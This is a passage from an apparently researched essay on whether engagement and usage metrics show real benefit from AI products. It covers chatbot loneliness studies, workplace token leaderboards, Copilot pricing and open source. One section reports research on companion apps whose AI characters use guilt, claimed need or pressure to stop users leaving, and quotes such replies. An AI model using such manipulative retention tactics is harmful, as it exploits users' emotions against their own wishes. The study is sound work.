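- p is the chance that an item tempts her into the next one without a decision. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

On average, she has had enough after 1/(1 − q) items. She then stays for another p/(1 − p) items, which give her nothing and cost her W each. The expected length of her session, T, and her net benefit, S, are

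T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, she doesn't open the app. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the company makes its content steadily more tempting.

| Moreishness, p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

The user's session doubles from 5 items to 10 while her benefit falls from 5 to zero. If the company goes any further, she quits. Staff who tracked only session length would see months of progress and then lose her without warning.

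The company could also have doubled the session by improving its content. If q rises to 0.9 and p stays at zero, she views 10 items and gains 10. A 10-item session can therefore be worth a great deal to her or nothing, and the company cannot tell which from its length.

People are often tempted by content they also value. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Her benefit then grows from 5 to 6 as p rises from 0 to 0.5, and falls to 4.2 as p rises further to 0.8. Time spent is therefore a good guide to benefit until p reaches 0.5 and a bad one after that.

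Return visits are a better sign of benefit than time spent in this model because the user's reflective side decides whether to open the app. A visit shows that she expects to gain something, but not how much. In the table, she visits both when she stands to gain 5 and when she stands to gain 1. Visits also indicate benefit only if she can predict her own behaviour. Someone who opens the app on impulse, or who does not notice its harms, could keep returning even if it leaves her worse off.

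Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy. The company still goes wrong because it can observe what users do but not how much they benefit, so a company without ads could make the same mistake.

The model fits a video feed better than a chatbot, because a chatbot's user has to write the next message. The closest equivalent to a tempting item is probably an answer that ends with an offer to do more. In August 2025, OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions. In the model's terms, these give the user's reflective side a chance to decide. OpenAI asks users whether this is a good time for a break and gives them two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

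### The precedent of social media

Twitter, now X, shows how much measured engagement can differ from what users say they want. In 2023 it ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply to, repost or linger on them. In its own earlier experiments, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking than with posts in chronological order.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February of that year. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

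Overall, users said they wanted the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking slightly more (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranking favoured tweets that expressed anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Users also felt worse about their political opponents after reading its choices. People therefore spent the extra time on Twitter reading some tweets they valued and some they would rather not have seen.

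This audit tests the effect of designing for engagement, because it compares two ways of choosing tweets for the same person. But it measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months and found that the ranking had no significant effect on political hostility.

Asking users what they want has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, the selection became less angry, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less criticism of the user's own side.

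### Two weeks without AI

Research on chatbots can show that using them affects people, that heavy users fare worse than light users, or that features designed to hold attention do harm. Only research on such features can test the claim that companies harm users by pursuing engagement, because a chatbot could make people lonelier even if its maker had never measured usage.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on use. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of common assistants and checked for new ChatGPT messages on any device. Most participants used AI for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned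 relationships or personal reflection.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. That would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, and they did not work noticeably more or less. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot as they normally would. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

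However, giving up AI did not detectably change people's mood or broader well-being. In written comments, 42.3% of the two-week group reported little or no change in their social lives. People may have had some more company and less convenience without feeling much different overall.

The experiment also has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although correcting for this gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who value it most.

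The number of minutes people normally spent with AI each day made no difference to how much their loneliness fell. Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, whom a company would count as its best-retained users. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI had become a bigger part of their routines, but they could not assign account ages at random, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

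### Heavy use and a more engaging voice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that looked at heavy use. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics.

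People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after adjusting for their starting scores. Fang and colleagues did not assign how long people used the chatbot, so they cannot tell whether heavy use caused these outcomes. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more.

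Most of the trial's participants were not heavy users by ordinary standards either. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly across the whole trial. There was no comparison group that didn't use the chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused those changes.

Comparing the voices tests a design choice, which comparing the amount of time spent does not. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. According to OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. A company can therefore make a product more engaging without detectable harm,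 at least over four weeks and with a feature that people may simply find pleasant.

At equal amounts of use, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavier users, non-personal conversation was associated with greater dependence. A company therefore could not identify the users at risk just by looking for emotional conversations.

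OpenAI also used software to analyse nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and found no signs of emotional engagement in the vast majority. Such signs were common only among a small group of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab warn that averages across the platform could hide any effect on these people.

### Using a chatbot as a companion

Emotional use is much more common on Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters such as fictional heroes, mentors and romantic partners. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use the service. Their study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

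More intense users reported higher well-being, but people who said companionship was their main reason for using the service reported lower well-being than others who used it equally intensely. Among people with other main reasons, well-being was 0.30 points higher for each standard deviation of intensity. Among those who came mainly for companionship, the difference was about zero (0.30 − 0.31), so intense use looked like a good sign only for people who came mainly for other reasons.

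These results depend on how the researchers measured use. Their intensity scale included pride in using chatbots as well as frequency, and happier people may take more pride in their hobbies. In the chat histories that 237 participants shared, intensity had no clear link to well-being. Only 11.8% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". When Zhang and colleagues classified people by those descriptions, companionship was still associated with lower well-being, but the gap did not vary with intensity.

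The survey was done at one point in time, so it cannot show whether AI companions make people unhappy or whether unhappy people seek them out. The second explanation must account for some of the link, since people with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use companions for companionship. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack" and Zhao says that companion apps are designed to promote engagement. Zhao may be right, but their survey did not test the effect of design because it only compared different kinds of user.

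In *Living with AI Companions*, the same team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. By then 108 had stopped using the service. Each additional standard deviation in intensity of use at the start nearly doubled the odds that someone was still a user. Coming to the service for companionship made no clear difference to those odds.

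People who stayed intensely engaged had slightly lower well-being a year later, mostly because they spent less time with other people in person. One standard deviation more intensity at the start went with only about 0.03 standard deviations less well-being through reduced in-person contact. Zhang and colleagues measured later use, social contact and well-being in the same survey, so they cannot establish which came first. Still, the people most likely to stay on Character.AI were not doing better, as they should have been if retention were a reliable sign of benefit there.

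*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. In the study, loneliness led people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then have made them lonelier. Other studies have found that chatbot companions relieve loneliness, at least in the short term, because people feel heard. Someone who feels better after each conversation has a good reason to return, even if the habit leaves her with less company in the long run.

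### Apps that delay goodbyes

The most direct evidence on design for engagement concerns what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps with 200 conversations each. They used GPT-4o to simulate a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two people classified each reply.

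Five of the apps used guilt, curiosity or pressure to try to keep the user from leaving in 374 of 1,000 replies. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, and was 26.5% for Character.AI. One reply was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation, did this in none of its 200 replies.

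This shows that such replies are common and avoidable, but not that the companies wrote them deliberately. Other users created many of the characters, and a model trained on romantic fiction might produce a clinging lover without being instructed to. Still, a company that rewarded long sessions would have little reason to remove the behaviour.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested how the replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

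| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Promise of one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

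Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they enjoyed it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the companion's promise that it had one more thing to say raised curiosity but did not change enjoyment. In a sample of conversations, three quarters of those who wrote back after a manipulative reply said again that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one participant who told the companion, "You take care of yourself too".

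The last column of the table shows that people said they would be more likely to abandon an app that grabbed their arm, claimed to need them or demanded an answer, so a company that tracked return visits might well discover that these replies drive users away. The promise of one more thing to say kept people longest and did not make them more likely to say they would quit. An A/B test on time spent would favour this promise, and a test on retention might not count against it.

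This is good evidence that a company can increase time spent without giving users anything they enjoy. However, De Freitas and colleagues demonstrate only a small harm, a minute or so of unwanted conversation and some irritation. They did not measure whether the replies made people lonelier or less happy later. Zhao and colleagues did measure loneliness, but they removed the whole product rather than just the features that hold attention. Designing chatbots for engagement could plausibly damage users' long-term well-being, but none of these experiments confirms that it does.

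### Which patterns of use are informative

Time spent becomes informative once a company knows what the user was trying to do. If a tenant who used to need ten minutes to understand a lease now needs four, and she comes back with the next one, both the shorter session and the return visit suggest that she benefited. If her sessions grow longer and she returns more often, she may be taking on harder problems or finding it hard to stop. Meta's researchers faced the same ambiguity when they predicted whether people would return within six hours.

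A return visit after a month without AI, or after trying a rival, is better evidence of benefit than an unbroken daily streak, because the user has experienced the alternative. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the two-week group later reported using AI less than the one-day group did. ChatGPT's records did not clearly confirm this, so the break may have changed participants' habits or only how they described them.

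Messages a user sends after saying goodbye should count against a product, or at least not in its favour. Companies can find these messages in their logs, although only some users announce that they are leaving. De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations on three chatbots, and more often in long ones.

Departures are informative too, especially when heavy users leave abruptly. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user who quits just as her sessions reach their longest has found that she is worse off using the product. But she might also have left because she finished a degree or moved to a competitor, so the company would have to ask her why. Her leaving would barely change the overall retention rate, because such users are few.

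## Workplace targets for AI use

AI use at work can be weaker evidence of benefit than AI use at home, because an employee whose manager tracks AI use may have to keep using a chatbot that doesn't help, while someone at home can stop. By early 2026 several large technology companies were tracking how much AI their employees used, and some employees responded by giving AI tasks that nobody needed done.

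### From productivity to a token count

An employer who pays for AI tools wants employees to get more useful work done. For a software team, that might mean fixing the faults that trouble customers most or writing code that colleagues can easily maintain. It can take months to see whether a team has done either, and a manager can't easily compare one team's repairs with another's.

AI use is much easier to measure than its benefits. A company can count the licences it has bought, the employees who open the tool each week, the share of new code that AI wrote, or the tokens each person uses. Licence counts show only how many people could use AI, and weekly counts show only how many did. The share of AI-written code shows how programmers produced the code, but not whether customers wanted it. Token counts are more detailed because they track each person's daily use in a unit that has a price,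 but they don't show whether the work was worth doing.

In 2026 the pursuit of high token use became known as "tokenmaxxing". Technology executives spent the spring promoting high token use as the mark of a good employee, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). The trend raised revenue for AI companies that bill by the token. Nvidia sells the chips that produce tokens, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of them.

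How much AI people use also depends on their job. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. Six months after a company adopted it, trainees and early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same company, and executives sent fewer. A company that ranked its staff by messages would therefore tend to put trainees above executives, regardless of what they had achieved.

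### Meta's leaderboard and the $1.4 million user

The best-known ranking was a leaderboard at Meta called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). It tracked token use across more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user accounted for 281 billion.

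Munis estimates that that user's 281 billion tokens could have cost more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. The arithmetic is correct, but the price is less certain because sellers charge different rates for the text a model reads and the text it writes, and large customers get discounts. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimates that Meta's 60.2 trillion tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, and guesses that Meta might have paid over $100 million. The table shows what each estimate implies.

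| Basis | Price per million tokens | Top user, 30 days | All of Meta, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gergely's guess at a discounted total | $1.66 | $0.47 million | $100 million |
| Munis's price | $5 | $1.4 million | $301 million |
| Gergely's estimate at public prices | $15 | $4.2 million | $900 million |

Even the lowest figure is probably more than the engineer's salary. The top user averaged over 100,000 tokens a second, day and night, and must have had many agents running at once.

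An employee built this leaderboard independently. It closed two days after The Information reported on it, and Meta told Munis that the employee had taken it down voluntarily. But Meta's own policies also encouraged AI use. The company had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, offered its highest performers bonuses of 200% or more, and reportedly kept a separate official dashboard of engineers' token use. "Impact" is a sensible goal, but an employee who doesn't know how managers will judge it may decide that a high token count can only help.

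A few Meta engineers told Gergely that people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, and that many colleagues left agents running with little to show for it. One engineer suspected that Meta wanted the usage because records of engineers working with AI could help train its next coding model. That would give some of the apparently wasted tokens a purpose, though records of pointless work would be poor training material.

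### Amazon, Microsoft, Salesforce and Uber

Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and tracked their token use on internal leaderboards. Some employees ran an in-house agent tool on unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts. Amazon said usage would not affect performance reviews, but several employees believed managers were watching the figures. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* quotes one employee who deliberately raised their ranking after being told in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. If that account is accurate, at least one manager did not follow the official policy.

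Amazon later withdrew KiroRank, a ranking that scored activity on its Kiro coding platform. The company described it as a beta project that employees had created. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said the ranking began with good intentions but had created extra costs, and told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Unlike KiroRank, the 80% target was company policy. It is also harder to abuse, because an employee can meet it with one short question a week, while a ranking rewards every additional token.

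At Microsoft, internal dashboards tracked tokens and the share of code that AI wrote. One engineer, who was fairly new and worried about job security, told Gergely about three ways to raise the numbers:

- asking AI about code when the documentation would have given the answer ten times faster
- having AI prototype features that the engineer had no intention of building
- giving an agent tasks that the engineer could do faster by hand, then watching it fail

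All three made the engineer slower, so in this case the count rose as productivity fell. One anonymous account can't show how common this was. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* describes a spreadsheet in which about 350 American employees shared their AI spending. The median was around $300 a month, while one employee reported $28,000 for 28 days. The figures were voluntary and unchecked, but they suggest that extreme spending was rare.

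Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend, which one engineer put at $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Engineers could also look up their colleagues' spending, and many aimed for slightly more than the average. If everyone spends 10% more than the previous month's average, the average triples in a year, even if nobody's work has changed.

Uber ranked teams by their total use of AI tools and spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, found it hard to connect the increase in usage to useful new features for customers. He said "That link is not there yet", but allowed that teams might be releasing more. His remarks show that Uber couldn't measure the benefit, though there may have been one.

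### The argument for a push

Employers have a reasonable case for setting targets. A new tool often slows people down while they learn it, so an employee who judges it by the first week may give up before it becomes useful. In Roytburg (2026), *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, the technology analyst Gil Luria similarly argued that people are rigid in how they work and most won't try something new without an incentive. He also expected that an incentive to use more AI would increase its use, whether or not that use was worthwhile.

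Earlier research by DORA, a Google programme that studies how software teams perform, found that about 30% of developers had little or no trust in AI's output. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, DORA's assessment of the trend, Conaway (2026) agrees that a leaderboard can get hesitant developers to experiment and can identify skilled users who could teach their colleagues, but concludes that the harms largely outweigh the benefits. Token counts measure AI use rather than the work produced, and they are easy to inflate. Employees may also accept poor code to keep up their numbers, worry about their jobs, or hide their best methods from competing colleagues.

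Most of this assessment rests on journalism and commentary. For instance, Conaway's claim that the biggest spenders get only slightly more work done at ten times the cost comes from a blog post. None of the evidence compares similar teams with and without a leaderboard, so it can't show how much learning or waste a leaderboard produces. DORA's conclusion is still more convincing than the case for ranking people, because employees at several companies independently described the behaviour DORA warns about.

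The argument for pushing employees to use AI supports only a modest target. Someone who has never tried a coding agent may learn a lot from a first month of regular use. That is a reason to ask everyone to use one for a month, perhaps with training, but not to reward the thousandth hour more than the hundredth. Once most employees know how to use the tool, they have little left to learn from meeting a target, and it mainly rewards consumption.

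Shopify, which makes software for online shops, seems to have got some benefit from the token leaderboard it built in 2025, when many developers were still experimenting with AI. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that he looked into what the biggest spenders were doing, which would probably have exposed anyone using tokens for show. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. This is the company's own account, but it does suggest that a token count can be useful when managers treat it as a reason to investigate rather than as a conclusion.

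The strongest claim for heavy spending comes from Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, who said his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive". If that is right, the engineer costs twice as much and produces at least five times as much, so each piece of work costs at most 40% as much as before. But Bosworth picked his best engineer, who may be unusually good at directing agents, so a colleague who spent as much on tokens wouldn't necessarily produce as much.

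Targets can also be unpleasant for the users who have to meet them. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 47% of middle managers and other staff who use AI at work said it had caused them at least one problem, such as stress, mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. The survey did not link these problems to targets, but the people who set targets seem to have a better experience of AI than those who must meet them.

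### Companies' AI use and their results

If token use were a good proxy for productivity, companies that used more tokens should get better results. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, reported that Chatterji and colleagues found no significant correlation between AI use and revenue per employee. Their study did not test whether AI raised revenue.

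Chatterji and colleagues compared each public company's use of ChatGPT with its revenue per employee in the previous year. Because the revenue came first, the comparison can show whether companies that already earned more per employee went on to use more AI, but not whether AI raised revenue. Forlini's article now carries a correction that makes this clear.

The estimate is also imprecise. After adjusting for company size, assets and industry, a company with twice the revenue per employee of another would use about 2.5% more tokens per employee, with a margin of error from roughly 10% fewer to 16% more. The estimate is based on 396 observations and covers only ChatGPT Enterprise, so a company whose programmers had moved to Claude Code would look like a light user of AI.

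The same paper contains a more favourable comparison based on 2025 revenue. Companies that used ChatGPT most intensively tended to have higher revenue and market value per employee than light users and companies without ChatGPT Enterprise, even after adjusting for industry and size. This doesn't show that AI raised revenue either, since successful companies can afford to spend more on AI. OpenAI employed three of the five authors and paid the other two as contractors, but they say plainly that their estimates are not causal and that they did not measure productivity.

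OpenAI is less careful in its marketing. Its announcement of the research, *From assistance to execution* (2026), calls the top 10% of customers by AI usage "frontier firms" and reports that they generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms. OpenAI acknowledges that this measure is a proxy for depth of use, but a customer who wants to be at the frontier could read it as advice to buy more tokens.

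In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, 37% of respondents told Tinkoff and colleagues that AI had contributed at least something to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. The share who said their organisation was using AI at scale rose from 38% to 44% over the same year. Yet 80% of those who used AI in their own work said it had made them more productive.

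One explanation is that the time people save does not turn into profit. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 employees, 42% said regular AI use saved them about a working day each week (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). But two thirds had received little or no guidance on how to use the time, and half were not spending it on other strategic projects. An employee who finishes early and goes home is better off, even though the company's profit doesn't change.

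Another explanation is that people overestimate how much time AI saves them, as the developers in METR's first speed trial did. Companies that sell AI also publish some of these self-reports. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) says that business users report saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, which is weak evidence of how much time they actually save.

The best evidence of gains comes from experiments on particular kinds of work. The review *AI and jobs* found that AI reliably speeds up writing, and METR's second trial suggested that it also speeds up programming, though with wide margins of error. Chatterji and colleagues note that in experiments the benefit depends on the worker, the task and how people check and use AI's output. A company-wide token count doesn't record any of this.

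### Why a missing correlation does not prove a missing effect

Suppose a researcher did have revenue figures from after companies adopted AI, and that heavy use raised revenue per employee by 3%. That gain would be valuable but hard to detect, because revenue per employee varies enormously between companies for other reasons. An oil company, for example, earns far more per employee than a restaurant chain. If the natural logarithm of revenue per employee has a standard deviation of 1, a comparison of 200 companies that use AI heavily with 200 that use it lightly has a margin of error of about 20% in either direction, which is much larger than the gain. To detect the gain reliably, the researcher would need more than 17,000 companies in each group.

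Measuring the change in each company's revenue would help. If those changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 700 companies in each group would be enough. The researcher would still have to account for why companies differ in their use of AI. If struggling companies adopt it to cut costs, it could look useless or even harmful when it is helping them.

Tokenmaxxing makes the problem worse. If half of the variation in token use between companies is waste unrelated to revenue, the measured effect of an extra token on revenue will be half the effect of a useful one. A company that rewards token use therefore damages one of the measures it could have used to tell whether AI was helping.

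Some benefits would not show up in revenue. If every company in an industry becomes more efficient, competition may force them to cut prices, so customers gain while revenue stays flat or falls. McKinsey's 37% is also only the share of people who report an effect, however small, so the total effect could have doubled since 2025 without changing that share.

The company-level figures published so far are little help in judging whether AI use raises profits, so an employer would do better to study its own teams.

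### From targets to caps

By the summer of 2026, many companies were trying to reduce the token use they had encouraged in the spring. Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain told the Associated Press that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. If a company spends $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers, its bill is $4 million a month, and doubling every two months would multiply that by 64 in a year. The price of a token had fallen by 90% since 2023, according to Rogelberg, but companies bought so many more that their total spending rose.

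*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting employees' AI use by June. About one in five people in McKinsey's survey said costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. Uber now allows each employee $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Willison (2026) calculates that an engineer with two tools could spend $36,000 a year. That is about a seventh of what Huang wanted an engineer earning $500,000 to spend.

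Microsoft gave each division a token budget in July and switched its default internal model to a cheaper one. Jay Parikh, the executive vice president who announced the changes, wrote that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for", according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets*. Angelo (2026) notes in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem* that Microsoft had also reportedly begun cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences and moving engineers to its own GitHub Copilot. A count of Claude Code licences would show a collapse in adoption, even if the engineers used as much AI as before.

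Unlike a leaderboard, a spending cap gives nobody a reason to waste tokens to climb a ranking, and it limits the waste if someone does so anyway. It can also improve decisions, as a price does. An engineer with $1,500 to spend has a reason to save the most expensive model for hard problems and write routine emails without it.

But a cap still measures only token use, so it limits useful spending as well as waste. Suppose one engineer spends $3,000 a month on tokens and saves the company $10,000, while another spends $1,400 on prototypes that nobody wants. A monthly cap of $1,500 would halve the first engineer's spending and have no effect on the second's. If managers still disapprove of low usage, the cap may become the new target, with everyone trying to finish the month just below it.

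McKinsey's survey gives some reason to worry about the first engineer. Tinkoff and colleagues defined "high performers" as people who attributed at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and called its impact significant. Of these, 18% said costs had constrained their use of coding agents, compared with 6% of other respondents. Companies may therefore be running into cost limits where AI is most valuable. However, the group contained only 92 people, so 18% is about 17 people, and companies that use more agents would run into cost limits more often anyway.

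High performers were also more likely to count employees' AI use in performance management, which is some evidence for targets. But they were twice as likely as others to have a defined way to measure the results of their AI projects, and nearly three times as likely to have redesigned how people work. The survey can't separate the effects of these practices, and respondents who are enthusiastic about AI might credit it with more profit.

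A company can learn more from a cap on AI use than from a usage count if reaching the cap prompts a conversation or an investigation. Uber's employees can exceed their cap with permission, according to The American Bazaar, which gives them an occasion to explain what the extra tokens are for. Shopify cuts off access when someone's daily spending spikes, and the person can renew it if the spending was deliberate. This has caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems.

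In *Optimizing the frontier* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposes a better aim, the best "real customer outcome per dollar". A cap limits the dollars but doesn't measure the outcome. Salesforce has tried to count completed work as "Agentic Work Units", but an agent can complete a task that nobody needed. Conaway suggests tracking each team's cost per accepted change and how much code it later has to rework, instead of ranking individuals. A team could still improve the first number by splitting its work into many small changes. Improving both numbers with throwaway prototypes would be harder, because colleagues would have to accept the code and then keep it without reworking it.

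## AI features and AI-written code in software products and open source

A software company can raise its count of AI users by adding AI to a product people already pay for. Those people don't have to decide anything, so the company doesn't need to persuade or pressure them, as an employer must with its staff. Open source projects, whose code anyone may use and change for free, can also gain downloads and contributions from AI while the people who maintain them lose income or time.

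### Copilot and the Classic plan

Microsoft 365 is a subscription to Word, Excel and other office programs. In October 2024 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Australian plans for home users. It raised the price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 a year and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Subscribers with automatic renewal would move to the new price at their next renewal unless they acted.

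The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft a year later. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, two emails and a blog post gave about 2.7 million subscribers the impression that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. They could also keep their existing features at the old price, without Copilot, on a "Classic" plan, but they had to select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page to find it. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid this plan to get more people onto the more expensive plans.

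Microsoft's first response was that "Consumer trust and transparency are top priorities", according to TweakTown's *Australian government sues Microsoft for 'deliberately' hiding Copilot-free Microsoft 365 plans*. The ACCC wants penalties and compensation for subscribers, but no ruling had appeared by early December 2026. New Zealand's Commerce Commission declined to investigate a complaint about the same practice, according to Gelling (2025) in *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator*. Britain's competition authority, however, opened an investigation in July 2026 into whether Microsoft had misled customers and obscured the cheaper plan, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*.

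If all 2.7 million Australians renewed at the higher price, Microsoft would collect between A$108 million and A$135 million more a year. The actual increase is probably smaller, because some people will have switched to the Classic plan or cancelled. Subscribers who use Copilot often may think it well worth A$50 a year, but those who never open it pay the same, and Microsoft can count both groups as customers with an AI plan.

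If Microsoft concealed the cheaper plan, as alleged, it also lost a way to learn how many people thought Copilot was worth the extra money. Had it offered the two plans side by side, the share of people who chose the more expensive one would have shown this. Renewals by people who did not know about the cheaper plan are very weak evidence of it.

### Access and active use

The number of people with access to a feature doesn't measure how many use it. On Freelancer.com, 65% of the members with access to a letter-writing button tried it, so counting everyone with access would have overstated the number of users by about half.

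Active use is a better measure, but it depends on what the company counts as use. If one press of an AI button counts, and 2% of 2.7 million subscribers press it by mistake in a month, the company gains 54,000 monthly users who didn't mean to use the feature. Turning a feature on by default can inflate the count much further. If an email program summarises every message by default, everyone who opens their inbox without having switched summaries off counts as an active user of AI.

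Switching a feature on by default can still be good for users. Many people never look through a settings menu, so a useful feature that starts switched off may not reach those it would help most. The default is easier to defend if switching the feature off is as simple as leaving it on and costs nothing extra. The company could then measure use by counting people who gave the assistant a task of their own and came back with another, instead of everyone who had the button on their screen.

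### A model of open source under vibe coding

Most software relies on open source packages, reusable code that programmers add to their own programs. Maintainers usually give their packages away and benefit indirectly, for example by selling extras to people who read the documentation or by building a reputation that leads to a better job. In "vibe coding", a person describes the software they want, and an AI agent chooses the packages and combines them. That person may never learn which packages they are using, let alone visit the maintainers' websites.

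*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of how AI-written code affects open source. In the model, a developer invests effort in building a package before finding out how good it is, then releases it only if the reward will justify the work of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. Quality varies greatly, so a few packages attract most of the users. Developers also build on each other's packages, so new ones take less work when more are available.

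The number of packages that developers share is proportional to π/τ, where π is the reward a maintainer gets per user and τ is the cost of releasing and maintaining a package.

Users choose a package and then decide whether to use it directly or through AI. The share who use AI is

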